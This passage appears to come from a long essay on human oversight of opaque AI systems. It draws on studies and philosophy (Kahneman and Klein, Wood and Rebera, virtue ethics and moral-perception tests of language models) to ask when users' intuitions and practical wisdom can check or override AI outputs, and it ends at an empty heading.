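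### Whether skilled users see more failures

Outside the laboratory, users often have to create their own feedback by checking and questioning answers. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025, using AI models to rate each user's skill and look for signs that the conversation had failed. They found failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. But the most skilled users openly reacted to the problem in 59% of their failures, compared with 12% for the least skilled.

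Skilled users therefore had a smaller share of conversations in which a failure passed without any comment, about 14% compared with about 21% for the least skilled users. Such failures made up 22% of all failures in skilled users' conversations and 86% in those of the least skilled.

Skilled users seem to fail more often in large part because they attempt harder tasks. The most skilled users' tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point difficulty scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. In a statistical model that also accounts for subject and conversation length, this gap in difficulty cuts the odds of success by more than half. Skilled users also seem to do slightly better than others would on the same tasks. With difficulty and the other factors held equal, the odds of success are about 40% higher at the highest of four skill levels than at the lowest.

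Task choice does not explain why failures are more visible with skilled users. In a similar model, each step up in skill roughly doubles the odds that a failure is visible. This result is partly built into the method, because the AI rated users as skilled if they did things like question answers and ask for corrections, and a failure counts as visible when the user reacts to it. A user who noticed a mistake, said nothing and looked up the answer elsewhere would seem both less skilled and unaware of the failure. The study shows that users who challenge a chatbot make more of its failures visible, but it cannot show that they learned to do this through experience, because it did not follow individual users over time.

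### How long familiarity takes

Learning where a system fails requires feedback, a system that stays the same, and enough cases of each kind. All three are harder to get when failures are rare. Suppose a diagnostic program misdiagnoses 10% of children, and children make up 1% of a hospital's patients. The program makes one such mistake in every 1,000 cases. By the 3/*n* rule, a doctor needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, which takes seven months at 20 cases per working day. If the doctor finds out the true diagnosis for only one patient in five, the time rises to three years. The developer may have replaced the program several times by then, and a single mistake would not be enough to reveal a pattern.

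Familiarity is therefore most useful for frequent tasks with quick and clear results. Psychologists set similar conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. A writer who accepts or rejects dozens of grammar suggestions a day, and knows enough grammar to judge them, can learn a checker's weaknesses within weeks. Bail judges never learn how the defendants they detain would have behaved if released, so decades on the bench may teach them little about when to override an algorithm that recommends release. Soldiers may see an autonomous weapon in combat only a few times, so most of what they know about it will have to come from exercises or, as Wood proposes, from taking part in its training.

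Organisations can speed up the process by pooling what their users see. Fifty doctors who each handle 20 cases a day will see 3,000 cases in three days. If the hospital records the program's confirmed mistakes and sorts them by type of patient, a newly hired doctor can learn about the program's problem with children on the first morning. The hospital can also test each update on past cases before installing it, including many that the old version got right, because its doctors have learned not to check cases like those.

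## When a hunch about a machine is worth following

A hospital's list of known mistakes can include only what somebody has put into words. Many people who work with a machine every day think they know more about it than they can put into words. A pilot may sense that an aircraft is about to give trouble, or a tank commander may feel that something is wrong with the vehicle, without being able to point to a sign. Wood thinks people who work closely with an opaque AI system can develop the same sense. On this view, people take in many small details without noticing, so a practised user may correctly predict a failure but be unable to say why. In war, where there may be no time to double-check data or read an explanation, a good gut feeling would be a fast check on whether to let a system act.

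Wood cites no study of the pilots or tank commanders, and such stories are weak evidence by themselves. People tend to remember feeling uneasy if the engine then failed, and to forget it if nothing happened.

### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

In 2009, the psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had expected to disagree about intuition, published a joint paper on when to trust it. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under great time pressure, usually by considering a single option. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong. In the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident when he assessed later candidates.

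In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a kind of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers then questioned them closely about particular babies and identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

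If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with what the person is trying to predict.
2. The person has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

A fire commander's feeling that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions. A trader's feeling that a share price will rise fails the first, because if public information predicted the rise, the price would already reflect it. The cues don't have to be perfect. Poker involves a lot of chance, but good players still learn to recognise favourable bets.

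Feeling certain about a hunch does not make it worth following. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or a crude mental shortcut. People often feel confident because their information is consistent, even when they have very little of it.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

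Skill at one task may not extend to a closely related one. An auditor may be good at judging whether customers' debts are in order and much worse at spotting fraud. This matters for AI because a user can have a hunch about the case or about the machine. A radiologist with 20 years of practice has had the chance to learn what a sick lung looks like, but if the hospital installed its diagnostic program last spring, she has had far less chance to learn how the program behaves when it is about to be wrong.

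### Whether an opaque system gives any warning

A tank engine that is wearing out may sound or vibrate differently before it fails, usually in the same way each time. A neural network that misclassifies a hoe as a rifle may give no such warning. It performs the same kind of calculation as when it is right and presents the answer in the same format. If nothing the user can perceive changes when the system is wrong, practice will not teach them to sense its mistakes.

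Wood accepts that AI systems and animals fail differently. A dog may make a mistake out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of a programming error, bad training data or an enemy's electronic interference, so its handler must look for different cues. But Wood does not say what these cues are, and there may be none in some of the cases that matter most. An enemy who tampers with the training data, for example, has reason to make the system look normal until it fails.

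Some systems show signs when they are more likely to be wrong. In the colorectal study described earlier, the program's label flickered more when it was less likely to be right, and the endoscopists made good use of this. Wood and Rebera say that getting to know a system includes learning to read the signs that it is operating at the edge of its capacity. Even when a recognition system's display looks the same as ever, a soldier who sees thick smoke or a crowd in unfamiliar clothing has reason to doubt it. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. However, a network may easily handle a scene that looks odd to a person and be misled by a detail in one that looks ordinary.

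The second condition is also hard to meet, because the system may rarely fail and updates can change how it fails. Feedback can also mislead users of AI, much as it misled the physician. Suppose a loan officer has a bad feeling about an applicant the system approved, and refuses the loan. Like a bail judge who detains a defendant, the officer never finds out whether the decision was wrong. After ten years, the officer may feel very sure of a hunch without ever having tested it.

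### Checking and overriding

Even a hunch that carries real information can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions about scans and is wrong 2% of the time. A doctor feels uneasy about 60% of its mistakes, but also about 5% of its correct answers. The odds that the program is wrong when the doctor feels uneasy are

(rate of mistakes / rate of correct answers) × (unease at mistakes / unease at correct answers)

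which is (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.60 / 0.05), or 12 to 49. In 1,000 scans, the doctor feels uneasy 61 times and is right to do so 12 times.

If the doctor reverses the program's answer on all 61 scans, this corrects 12 mistakes and creates 49 new ones, so wrong answers rise from 20 to 57. If the doctor instead orders a further test on those scans, and the test is accurate, it catches 12 of the program's 20 mistakes. Catching as many by testing scans at random would take about 600 tests. The hunch is therefore a good reason to check the program's answer, but not to overrule it.

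When a soldier has no time to check a hunch, the decision should depend on how much harm each possible error would do. A soldier who suspects there is a one-in-five chance that the target is a civilian may be right to hold fire if the enemy can be engaged later. Switching off a missile defence on an equally weak hunch while missiles are incoming could kill everyone the system protects.

### Thinking aloud about a program's advice

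Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people use intuition when deciding whether to follow a program. They had 26 people think aloud as they worked. Half judged from a short profile whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again in a new order with the program's answer and an explanation. The program was right about ten cases and wrong about six.

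For half of the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature, such as a person's age or a word in the biography, counted towards the program's answer. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the program's training data, with the program's answer and the true answer for each.

Chen and colleagues use "intuition" broadly, for any belief or rule of thumb that people bring to a decision. They found three kinds, each of which gave participants a route to overriding the program:

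- *Intuition about the outcome.* Some participants felt sure of the answer and ignored the program. One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and so dismissed its prediction about a driver.
- *Intuition about features.* Participants looked for details that the program seemed to have misjudged, such as a person's age counting for too little, and treated them as evidence against its answer.
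- *Intuition about the program's limits.* Participants noticed signs that the program was unreliable in the case at hand, or thought of general weaknesses such as bias.

The table shows how often the answers were right.

| | Income | Profession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants alone | 61% | 60% |
| Participants with explanations by feature | 61% | 64% |
| Participants with explanations by example | 71% | 71% |

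Explanations that listed features seem to have interfered with participants' own judgement. When participants had been right alone and the program was wrong, they kept their correct answer in only 13 of 31 cases if the explanation listed features, compared with 24 of 38 if it gave examples. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". Others could not tell whether a feature deserved its weight and deferred to the program.

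The examples gave participants a useful cue. In all 23 cases where the program had been wrong about both of the similar people, it was also wrong about the new person, and participants reached the right answer in 20 of them. When the program was wrong about the new person but had been right about both examples, participants reached the right answer in only 9 of 33 cases. This fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition well, because participants corrected the program when there was a valid sign that it was failing and mostly missed its mistakes otherwise.

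The cue would probably be less dependable in normal use, because the researchers deliberately included an unusually large share of the program's mistakes. The sample was also small, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. Almost three-quarters of the participants either used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Mainly these participants mentioned the general limitations of AI, so people without such experience, such as a nurse or a bank clerk, might not think of them.

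The experiment is also quite different from the case of Wood's tank commander. Participants had practised on only five cases with feedback, far too few to develop skilled intuition. Thinking aloud captures only what people can say, so the study is better evidence about beliefs they can state than about hunches they cannot explain.

### Child-welfare workers and the wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see what professionals do when a program misleads them. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that uses official records about the family to rate the risk in each case from 1 to 20. Because of the fault, the program got some of this information wrong, often recording a zero instead of the correct value. Most scores were still correct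 or nearly so, but some were much too high or too low.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, and around 30% if it was not. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the program marked some cases for mandatory investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop these cases. They investigated 66% of all marked cases, but 57% of those marked by mistake.

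After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to provide the family with services, which gives a partial check on the hotline workers' judgement. In the 11 to 15 range, more than half of the investigated families with too low a score were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers were right to worry about the first group. But the figures cover only the families they chose to investigate, so they cannot show how many children in danger were missed. The social worker's decision is also a professional judgement, not proof that a child was at risk.

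These overrides were probably not hunches about the program. The workers had heard the calls and could look up each family's correct records, and they do not seem to have discovered the fault. They may have seen that a family was in trouble and given this more weight than the score. If so, these were close to the broken-leg cases described earlier, in which a person has information that the program lacks. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to judge cases before the program arrived, and that people who start with it may not do as well. Research by Cheng and Chouldechova, cited by Chen and colleagues, gives this worry some support. It found that less experienced child-welfare workers followed risk scores more closely, while senior workers did more screening of their own.

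### Doctors who question the machine and doctors who do not

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital using opaque tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The radiologists in only one department regularly questioned the tool's results and worked them into their own judgement. Field research like this can show how doctors deal with results they cannot explain, but to show that the questioning led to better diagnoses, researchers would have to compare the radiologists' decisions with what was actually wrong with the patients.

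*Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) describes something closer to Wood's wordless hunch. Van Voorst, an anthropologist, spent time with Dutch dermatologists whose program estimated from photographs whether a mole was cancerous. The program rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. When it gave one high-risk result, a dermatologist zoomed in, said that something was off and wanted to see the patient before doing anything else. None of the doctors could explain how they knew when to doubt the program. "You just know," said one, who had finished medical training about three years earlier.

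Van Voorst calls this a "mechanical sixth sense", a term the anthropologist Jeannette Pols had used in describing nurses who cared for patients remotely. On a home visit, a nurse might notice unwashed dishes or an unwashed patient. Nurses who had only a webcam and some data could not see such signs, so they became more alert to anything doubtful in the data and contacted patients more often.

In an Estonian laboratory, by contrast, van Voorst found that staff oversaw an AI program in name only. The program searched blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. Staff agreed that a human must always oversee AI, but they treated the program's results as facts on which to base new research. The head of the department laughed at the idea that it could make a mistake. Nobody van Voorst interviewed knew how it reached its results. Staff also seemed unaware that a drug company had funded its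 development and asked for a program that would detect diseases the company had treatments for or was developing treatments for.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain the contrast. The dermatologists could judge a mole themselves, and they could soon get evidence about whether an alarm was false by examining the patient. The Estonian staff worked with numbers rather than patients, on a task no human had ever done, so they had nothing to compare the results with. Van Voorst admits that this makes it unfair to compare the two groups.

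Van Voorst did not report checking people's judgements against outcomes in either place. The Dutch doctors' hunches may have been excellent, or they may have led the doctors to dismiss a few real cancers. Their feedback was probably lopsided too. A doctor who follows up an alarm can learn that it was false, but one who dismisses it may hear nothing more unless the patient returns with cancer. The Estonian program may have been as accurate as its users believed, but they would not have known if it wasn't.

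### Putting hunches to the test

Some doctors would prefer not to depend on this kind of judgement. In a 2025 editorial, the cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar call for a clear separation between the work of radiologists and the work of AI, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). They argue that radiologists often struggle to decide when to trust the AI over themselves, as Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* reports. Separate roles would spare them many of these decisions. But the editorial does not test the proposal, which could have a drawback, because radiologists who no longer read the same scans as the program would have fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

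Existing counts of overrides do not show how good hunches are. The clinical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed in 2026 show how often doctors were right to overrule an AI system, but not whether those doctors had a reason or only a feeling.

A hospital could measure how well its doctors' hunches pick out the program's mistakes. Doctors would press a button whenever one of the program's answers made them uneasy, before learning anything more about the patient. The hospital would then run an independent test on all of these cases and on a random sample of the others, which would give it the two rates of unease in the formula above for each doctor and each kind of scan. If a doctor was uneasy about correct answers as often as about mistakes, that doctor's hunches would be worthless as a guide to the program, however strong they felt.

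## The argument from virtue and practical wisdom

A hospital can check a doctor's hunch about a scan because the patient either has the disease or does not. Other doubts about a machine's output cannot be checked this way. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier, and the officer watching the screen may still feel that nobody should shoot him. Wood and Rebera argue from virtue ethics that people of good character and practical judgement handle such doubts well, and that the same qualities can help them use systems they cannot see inside.

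### Habit, practical wisdom and rules

Virtue ethicists focus on character and ask what an honest, brave and fair person would do. In the West, this tradition goes back to Aristotle in the fourth century BC. Utilitarians, by contrast, judge an act by its consequences, and followers of Immanuel Kant ask whether it fits a principle that everyone could follow.

Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practice, as they learn to play the harp by playing it. A child who shares her toys every day gradually comes to like sharing. Practice trains feelings as well as actions. A man who returns a lost wallet while wishing he could keep it has done the right thing but is not yet fully honest.

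For Aristotle, a virtue lies between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Where it lies depends on the circumstances. For example, a gift that would be stingy from a millionaire might be foolish from someone who can't pay the rent. Finding the right point takes practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the ability to see what to do in a situation that rules do not settle. People also need it when virtues conflict, as when a doctor wants to be both honest and kind about a bad diagnosis.

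In 1979, the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody could write practical wisdom out as a set of rules. Consider the rule that doctors should tell patients the truth. It needs an exception for patients who have asked not to know, and then another if the patient's partner might catch the disease. McDowell thinks that however long the list gets, a case will eventually turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike a good person as wrong.

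McDowell supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to keep adding 2 reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. A teacher could give him another rule explaining the first, but he might misapply that one too. If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of how to continue from earlier cases, acting kindly probably does as well.

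### From virtue to opaque systems

Wood and Rebera apply this view to AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. People with good character and experience notice what matters in a situation, even when they are not looking for it.
2. Nobody can codify this ability. If engineers could, they would probably have built it into the opaque system or into another system that oversees it.
3. People can turn the ability on the machine itself. An officer can sense that a system is near the limit of what it can do, much as she can sense that a colleague is struggling, without seeing inside either.
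4. Therefore, people with good character, sound judgement and some technical knowledge can use opaque systems responsibly.

Users need to know roughly how the system works, what mistakes it might make and how bad these could be. Someone who knows none of this should not deploy the system, and someone who knows only a little should set tight limits on where and when it operates. Wood and Rebera also think that people should avoid opaque systems unless they expect a clear benefit.

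Their main example for the first two steps is the "naked soldier". The political philosopher Michael Walzer discussed several such cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In one, the poet Robert Graves was sniping in the First World War when he saw a German soldier taking a bath. The man was a lawful target, but Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. A targeting system might identify the German correctly but miss what made Graves hesitate, because nobody can train it on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. Wood and Rebera argue that the system would not register that there was anything to consider, though they do not claim that shooting the man would be wrong.

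Graves then handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German. Two experienced soldiers had the same man in their sights and acted differently, and an account of virtue without rules makes it hard to show which judged better.

The example also gives little support to the third step. Graves could see that a bathing man was defenceless because he had spent his life among people. To sense that a network is about to misclassify a hoe as a rifle, an officer needs experience of that network and feedback on its errors, and a humane officer may have neither. If she launches an autonomous weapon that then loses contact, she cannot stop it from attacking a bathing soldier. Her virtue can affect only whether she launches it and what limits she sets beforehand.

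### Intellectual virtues

Wood and Rebera say that users also need intellectual virtues, which are traits that help people think well. They name three but say little about how each would work. In practice, they might look like this:

- *Algorithmic literacy* means understanding enough about AI systems to ask the right questions. Before using a recognition system in the Arctic, an officer asks whether the training images included snow and whether the software has changed since the last exercise.
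- *Epistemic courage* means standing by a well-founded belief when this is costly. An analyst tells an impatient general that the system's list of targets looks wrong.
- *Intellectual humility* means recognising the limits of what one knows. A radiologist who disagrees with a very accurate program accepts that she is probably the one who is mistaken.

When a user disagrees with an AI system, courage and humility can call for opposite responses. Practical wisdom should settle the conflict, but telling people to be wise does not tell them whether to override the system. The evidence on overrides supports more definite advice, which is to follow a system with a better record than the user's unless the user has information it lacks or recognises a situation it handles badly. Virtue may still explain why some people follow that advice under pressure and others do not.

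Wood and Rebera relate these traits to the "technomoral virtues" described by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), Vallor lists twelve, including honesty, self-control, humility, empathy and courage. She thinks people should cultivate traits that will serve them in situations nobody foresaw, because technology changes too quickly and unpredictably for people to write rules in advance for every use. Her project is broader than Wood and Rebera's, since it concerns how whole societies can live well with new technology.

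### Practical wisdom in design

Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, use a more modest idea of practical wisdom. In their account, its two main parts are broad knowledge and skill, and awareness of one's own limits and those of the situation. People can have it in one field and lack it in another, and most can acquire it with training. Karlan and Allen leave open whether a practically wise person must also be morally good.

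Karlan and Allen begin with an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road with her bicycle. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the car had been driving well and she had mostly been looking at her phone. Karlan and Allen place part of the blame on the design, because Uber could have foreseen that a person with nothing to do for hours would become bored and complacent.

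They therefore want practical wisdom at every stage of a system's life. Designers should anticipate how it could go wrong. Microsoft's designers failed to in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter and was posting racist and sexist messages within a day. Programmers should test their code in the conditions that users will face. Marketers should stop calling an algorithm "safe" as if safety did not depend on how people use it, and regulators may have to make them stop. Users should look for a system's limits themselves, in practice environments where failures harm nobody.

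"Practical wisdom" could easily become a name for whatever would have prevented an accident. Microsoft might have avoided the trouble with Tay by following a simple rule against letting a chatbot learn from unfiltered messages. But the practice environments are a good idea whatever we call the skill they teach. An officer who has seen a recognition system fail fifty times in exercises has some of the experience that Wood and Rebera's third step requires.

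### Whether machines can learn what nobody can write down

The second step of the argument has a serious weakness, because AI systems can learn tasks for which nobody can write a complete set of rules. Neural networks learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs this way, from examples. If McDowell is right, programmers cannot capture moral judgement in written rules, as symbolic AI would require. But the systems that Wood and Rebera discuss also learn from examples, a little like Aristotle's pupils, so the absence of rules does not show that they could never learn to notice what matters.

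*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, an early attempt to teach a network moral judgement. Delphi was trained on people's ethical judgements, such as that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. It coped well with many situations it had not seen before. However, someone had already described each situation in a short phrase that contained the relevant facts, whereas Graves had to pick them out for himself.

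Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this ability in two experiments. Six language models and members of the public were given moral scenarios and had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. In each experiment, nearly 600 raters compared pairs of answers. In the first, which used scenarios from earlier research, none of the models did significantly worse than the public at any of the five tasks, and some did better. The second used new scenarios in which irrelevant details surrounded the important facts, and three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at identifying the morally relevant features.

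That result seems to favour Wood and Rebera, but the gap was modest. Based on the weakest model's score, raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. Professional philosophers did no better than the public at any of the tasks, which seems consistent with Aristotle's view that people become good through practice rather than theory.

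The second experiment also casts doubt on a claim in *Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023). They divide practical wisdom into not-knowing, emotions, sensory perception, experience, intuition, general knowledge and practical skill, and argue that most of these do not transfer to AI. By "not-knowing" they mean staying alert to what one may have missed, like an emergency nurse who remembers that a routine complaint can hide something serious. They think automated systems cannot do this because such systems need known data and fixed goals. Yet one of the models in the experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was better than the public at identifying missing information that might matter.

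Newer models seem harder to distract. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios. They then repeated the request with an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added, and used a program to score how similar in meaning each pair of lists was. The models' average similarity scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but had much less effect on their content.

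A stable list can still be a bad one, since a model that gave the same bland answer every time would get a perfect score. The later study also had no human comparison. Both studies used written scenarios, in which somebody had already described the scene, so they are weak evidence about a model watching live video. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people in several studies gave more credit to language models' answers on moral matters than to other people's, but it also points to failures that give reason to doubt that the models have robust moral competence.

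These experiments do not show that machines have practical wisdom, but they make it risky to argue from the claim that machines can never notice what matters. A narrower claim is easier to defend. A recognition system that can output only "threat" or "no threat" cannot report that the threat is in the bath, so its user has to notice. A general model given the same video might well include the bath in its description. An army could add such a model as a check, but its soldiers would then have a second opaque system to judge.

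Wood and Rebera also want a person involved because machines cannot take responsibility. This reason would still hold even if a machine noticed everything a person notices. It supports having a person who answers for the decision, but it does not show that this person will decide better than the machine.

### Whether character is stable

Wood and Rebera's argument relies on people acting well under pressure. Philosophers and psychologists known as situationists doubt that character is stable enough for this. They point to experiments in which trivial circumstances changed how people behaved. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) mention two such experiments in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* The smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful in one, and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful in the other.

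A better-known experiment is more relevant to soldiers and doctors. In 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk, and each passed a man slumped in a doorway on the way. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, but only 10% of those in a great hurry did. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Wood and Rebera recommend good character as a guide when "time is short and lives are on the line", but these students were much less likely to help when they were short of time.

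One reply is that the experiments are weak, and 40 students is a small sample. Another is that Aristotle thought full virtue was rare, so we should expect ordinary people to fall short. The second reply protects the theory but makes the proposal less useful, because an army that needs thousands of operators cannot depend on a rare quality.

A third reply is to expect less of character. A soldier might reliably call off a doubtful strike because she has practised doing so under time pressure, even if she walks past strangers who need help when she is late. This fits Karlan and Allen's view that people can be wise in one field and not in another. Organisations could also improve working conditions. If hurry and noise make people overlook what matters, a quieter control room and an extra minute to decide may help as much as a course in ethics.

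Irrelevant circumstances can also affect AI models' moral choices. Shaw and colleagues put short emotional stories before unrelated moral choices and measured how four models' answers changed. When the right choice was clear, an unpleasant story made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, about 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose it. In ambiguous dilemmas, the stories shifted the choices of all four models by at least 10 points on average. These results are compatible with the stable lists in the later study by Kilov and colleagues, because a model could keep listing the same features and still choose differently. Three of the four models Shaw and colleagues tested were very small, so their results may not apply to the best current models.

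### Deciding who is fit to use a system

Wood and Rebera say that people who lack the character or judgement to use opaque systems well may have to be kept away from such decisions entirely. Somebody must then decide who these people are, although Wood and Rebera also stress that many good human traits cannot be quantified.

They reply that this is nothing new, since commanders are expected to know their subordinates' strengths and weaknesses and already give them more or less freedom accordingly. A commander who sees that a soldier is in distress gives explicit orders instead of leaving decisions to the soldier. Similarly, a commander could let one officer decide when to use an opaque system and forbid another to use it.

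This works well for obvious problems like exhaustion or panic. It is less convincing for the skill of judging a machine, which may not show in an officer's general conduct. A supervisor who went by seniority or boldness would not have found the bail judges who improved on an algorithm. Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates were confident but almost worthless, although a commander who has worked with someone for a year knows much more about that person than Kahneman knew about the candidates. The commander may also be a poor judge of both people and machines, and someone more senior has to notice that.

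Measuring practical wisdom could help, but the philosopher Jason Swartwood objects that psychologists cannot measure its parts until they have a plausible account of what it means to succeed at it. Karlan and Allen reply that wisdom is nothing more than those parts, so researchers can measure each one separately. An army could do the same in exercises by planting errors in a system's output and recording which officers catch them, how often officers raise false alarms, and whether they admit when a problem is beyond their competence.

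Moral perception is harder to score. The exercise could include a bathing soldier and record which officers mention him, but the examiners might disagree about what an officer should do next. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 73% of raters sided with the majority on which answer was better. Each comparison had eight or nine raters, so random choices would have produced about 64%. People agree about good moral reasoning more than chance would predict, but probably not enough to justify an army ending someone's career over one score.

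Wood and Rebera treat good character as one safeguard alongside technical safeguards and institutional rules, and do not expect it to prevent every accident. They appeal to the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which each precaution is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If a technical limit stops 90% of a system's dangerous errors and a careful officer catches 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. But if the officer tends to miss the same errors as the limit, more get through, up to 10%. This is more likely if the officer trusts the limit and stops looking carefully.

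The model also leaves out the harm a precaution can do, such as the wrong overrides in the knee study. The comparison with cheese therefore fits best when a person can only stop a system and stopping it unnecessarily does little harm.

### Whether using AI erodes practical wisdom

If practical wisdom comes from practice, people who hand their decisions to AI may lose it. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that this is the most serious reason to worry about AI. A manager whose software chooses job candidates no longer has to weigh one applicant's experience against another's promise. The software may choose more fairly than the manager did, but the manager still gets less practice. Eisikovits and Feldman also fear that people who make fewer judgements at work could become worse at making them in private life.

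They agree with Wood and Rebera that practical wisdom is central to a good human life but, unlike them, think AI can imitate its results. They argue that a program that adjusts its weights after each example is doing something like what Aristotle described. They think the danger comes from AI being good enough to replace human judgement.

Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku look for a compromise. They imagine an AI that is much wiser than people and has no dangerous aims of its own. If people always deferred to it, they would avoid many mistakes but stop exercising their reason. Tsai and Ku suggest that people should instead "heed" it, by working out their own answer first, comparing it with the AI's, trying to understand any difference, and leaning towards the AI where it is clearly superior. They answer the objection that this wastes effort by noting that people still walk for their health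 when driving would be quicker.

But a walker gives up only her own time, whereas a doctor who keeps her judgement in practice by making the decision herself can harm the patient if she is wrong. The radiologists in the knee study also formed their own view before seeing the program's advice, and then kept it too often. Doctors could practise more safely on old cases with known outcomes, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

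Yang is more optimistic in *Against Moral Deference*, and thinks that AI can take over tiring routine work, leaving people more attention for difficult judgements, and that people can learn something whenever they disagree with it. This may be true for people who are already skilled, but beginners often learn from routine work, and a disagreement teaches them little unless they find out who was right. These arguments are about what could happen. Showing how much judgement people lose would require measuring it over several years of AI use.

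Wood and Rebera reply that their proposal would keep people in practice, because users would hand over a decision only when their own judgement was not enough. They admit that this would not protect a skill that people always hand over first, and that they have no sure way to prevent its loss. They hope that people who lose a technical skill might gain in judgement and self-knowledge. But knowing that he can no longer read a map would do little to help a navigator whose satellite signal has failed.

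## Judgement as a limited supply, and when to hand a task over

Wood and Rebera offer a rule for deciding when to hand a task to an opaque system. It assumes that people have a limited supply of judgement, which they use up by making decisions and recover by resting. A navigator who refuses all help on a long night may be too tired by dawn to notice a mistake, though letting a satellite system plot every course would put them out of practice.

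### The rule and the commander

Wood and Rebera think that, all else being equal, people should do a task themselves or use a "deterministic" system, roughly one that follows known rules, rather than an opaque one. They allow exceptions when an opaque system clearly improves results, streamlines the work or needs less input for the same output. Their test for handing over a task is whether the user would otherwise run out of judgement for current tasks and be unable to recover enough for later ones.

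People differ in how much judgement they have and how fast they use it up. A veteran commander may quickly and easily settle a question that exhausts a novice. Stress and fatigue also drain the supply. Someone running low should make fewer decisions or none at all, and Wood and Rebera remark that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision".

In their main example, an adversary is mobilising aircraft and ground units but has not yet attacked. The commander on the other side can handle the threats she faces now. But if the enemy opens another front, adds a new type of threat or starts sabotage behind her lines, she will have more to decide than she can decide well. Her deterministic systems cannot take over enough of the work, and her superiors and subordinates have no capacity to spare. If she carries on alone, small lapses may go unnoticed and add up to fatal mistakes.

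She could instead have an opaque system analyse surveillance data, or let one launch interceptors by itself under conditions she sets in advance. She could even let a system run the whole process of finding and attacking targets, but only for incoming missiles and drones. Handing over a task to save judgement also uses some, because she has to choose the system and set its limits.

Wood and Rebera imagine a "judgment meter" that runs from 100 to 0, and conclude that anyone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the mission or the day very near 0. In their view, people who still have plenty of judgment left delegated unnecessarily, and should think about how to assess themselves better next time.

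### An invented example with numbers

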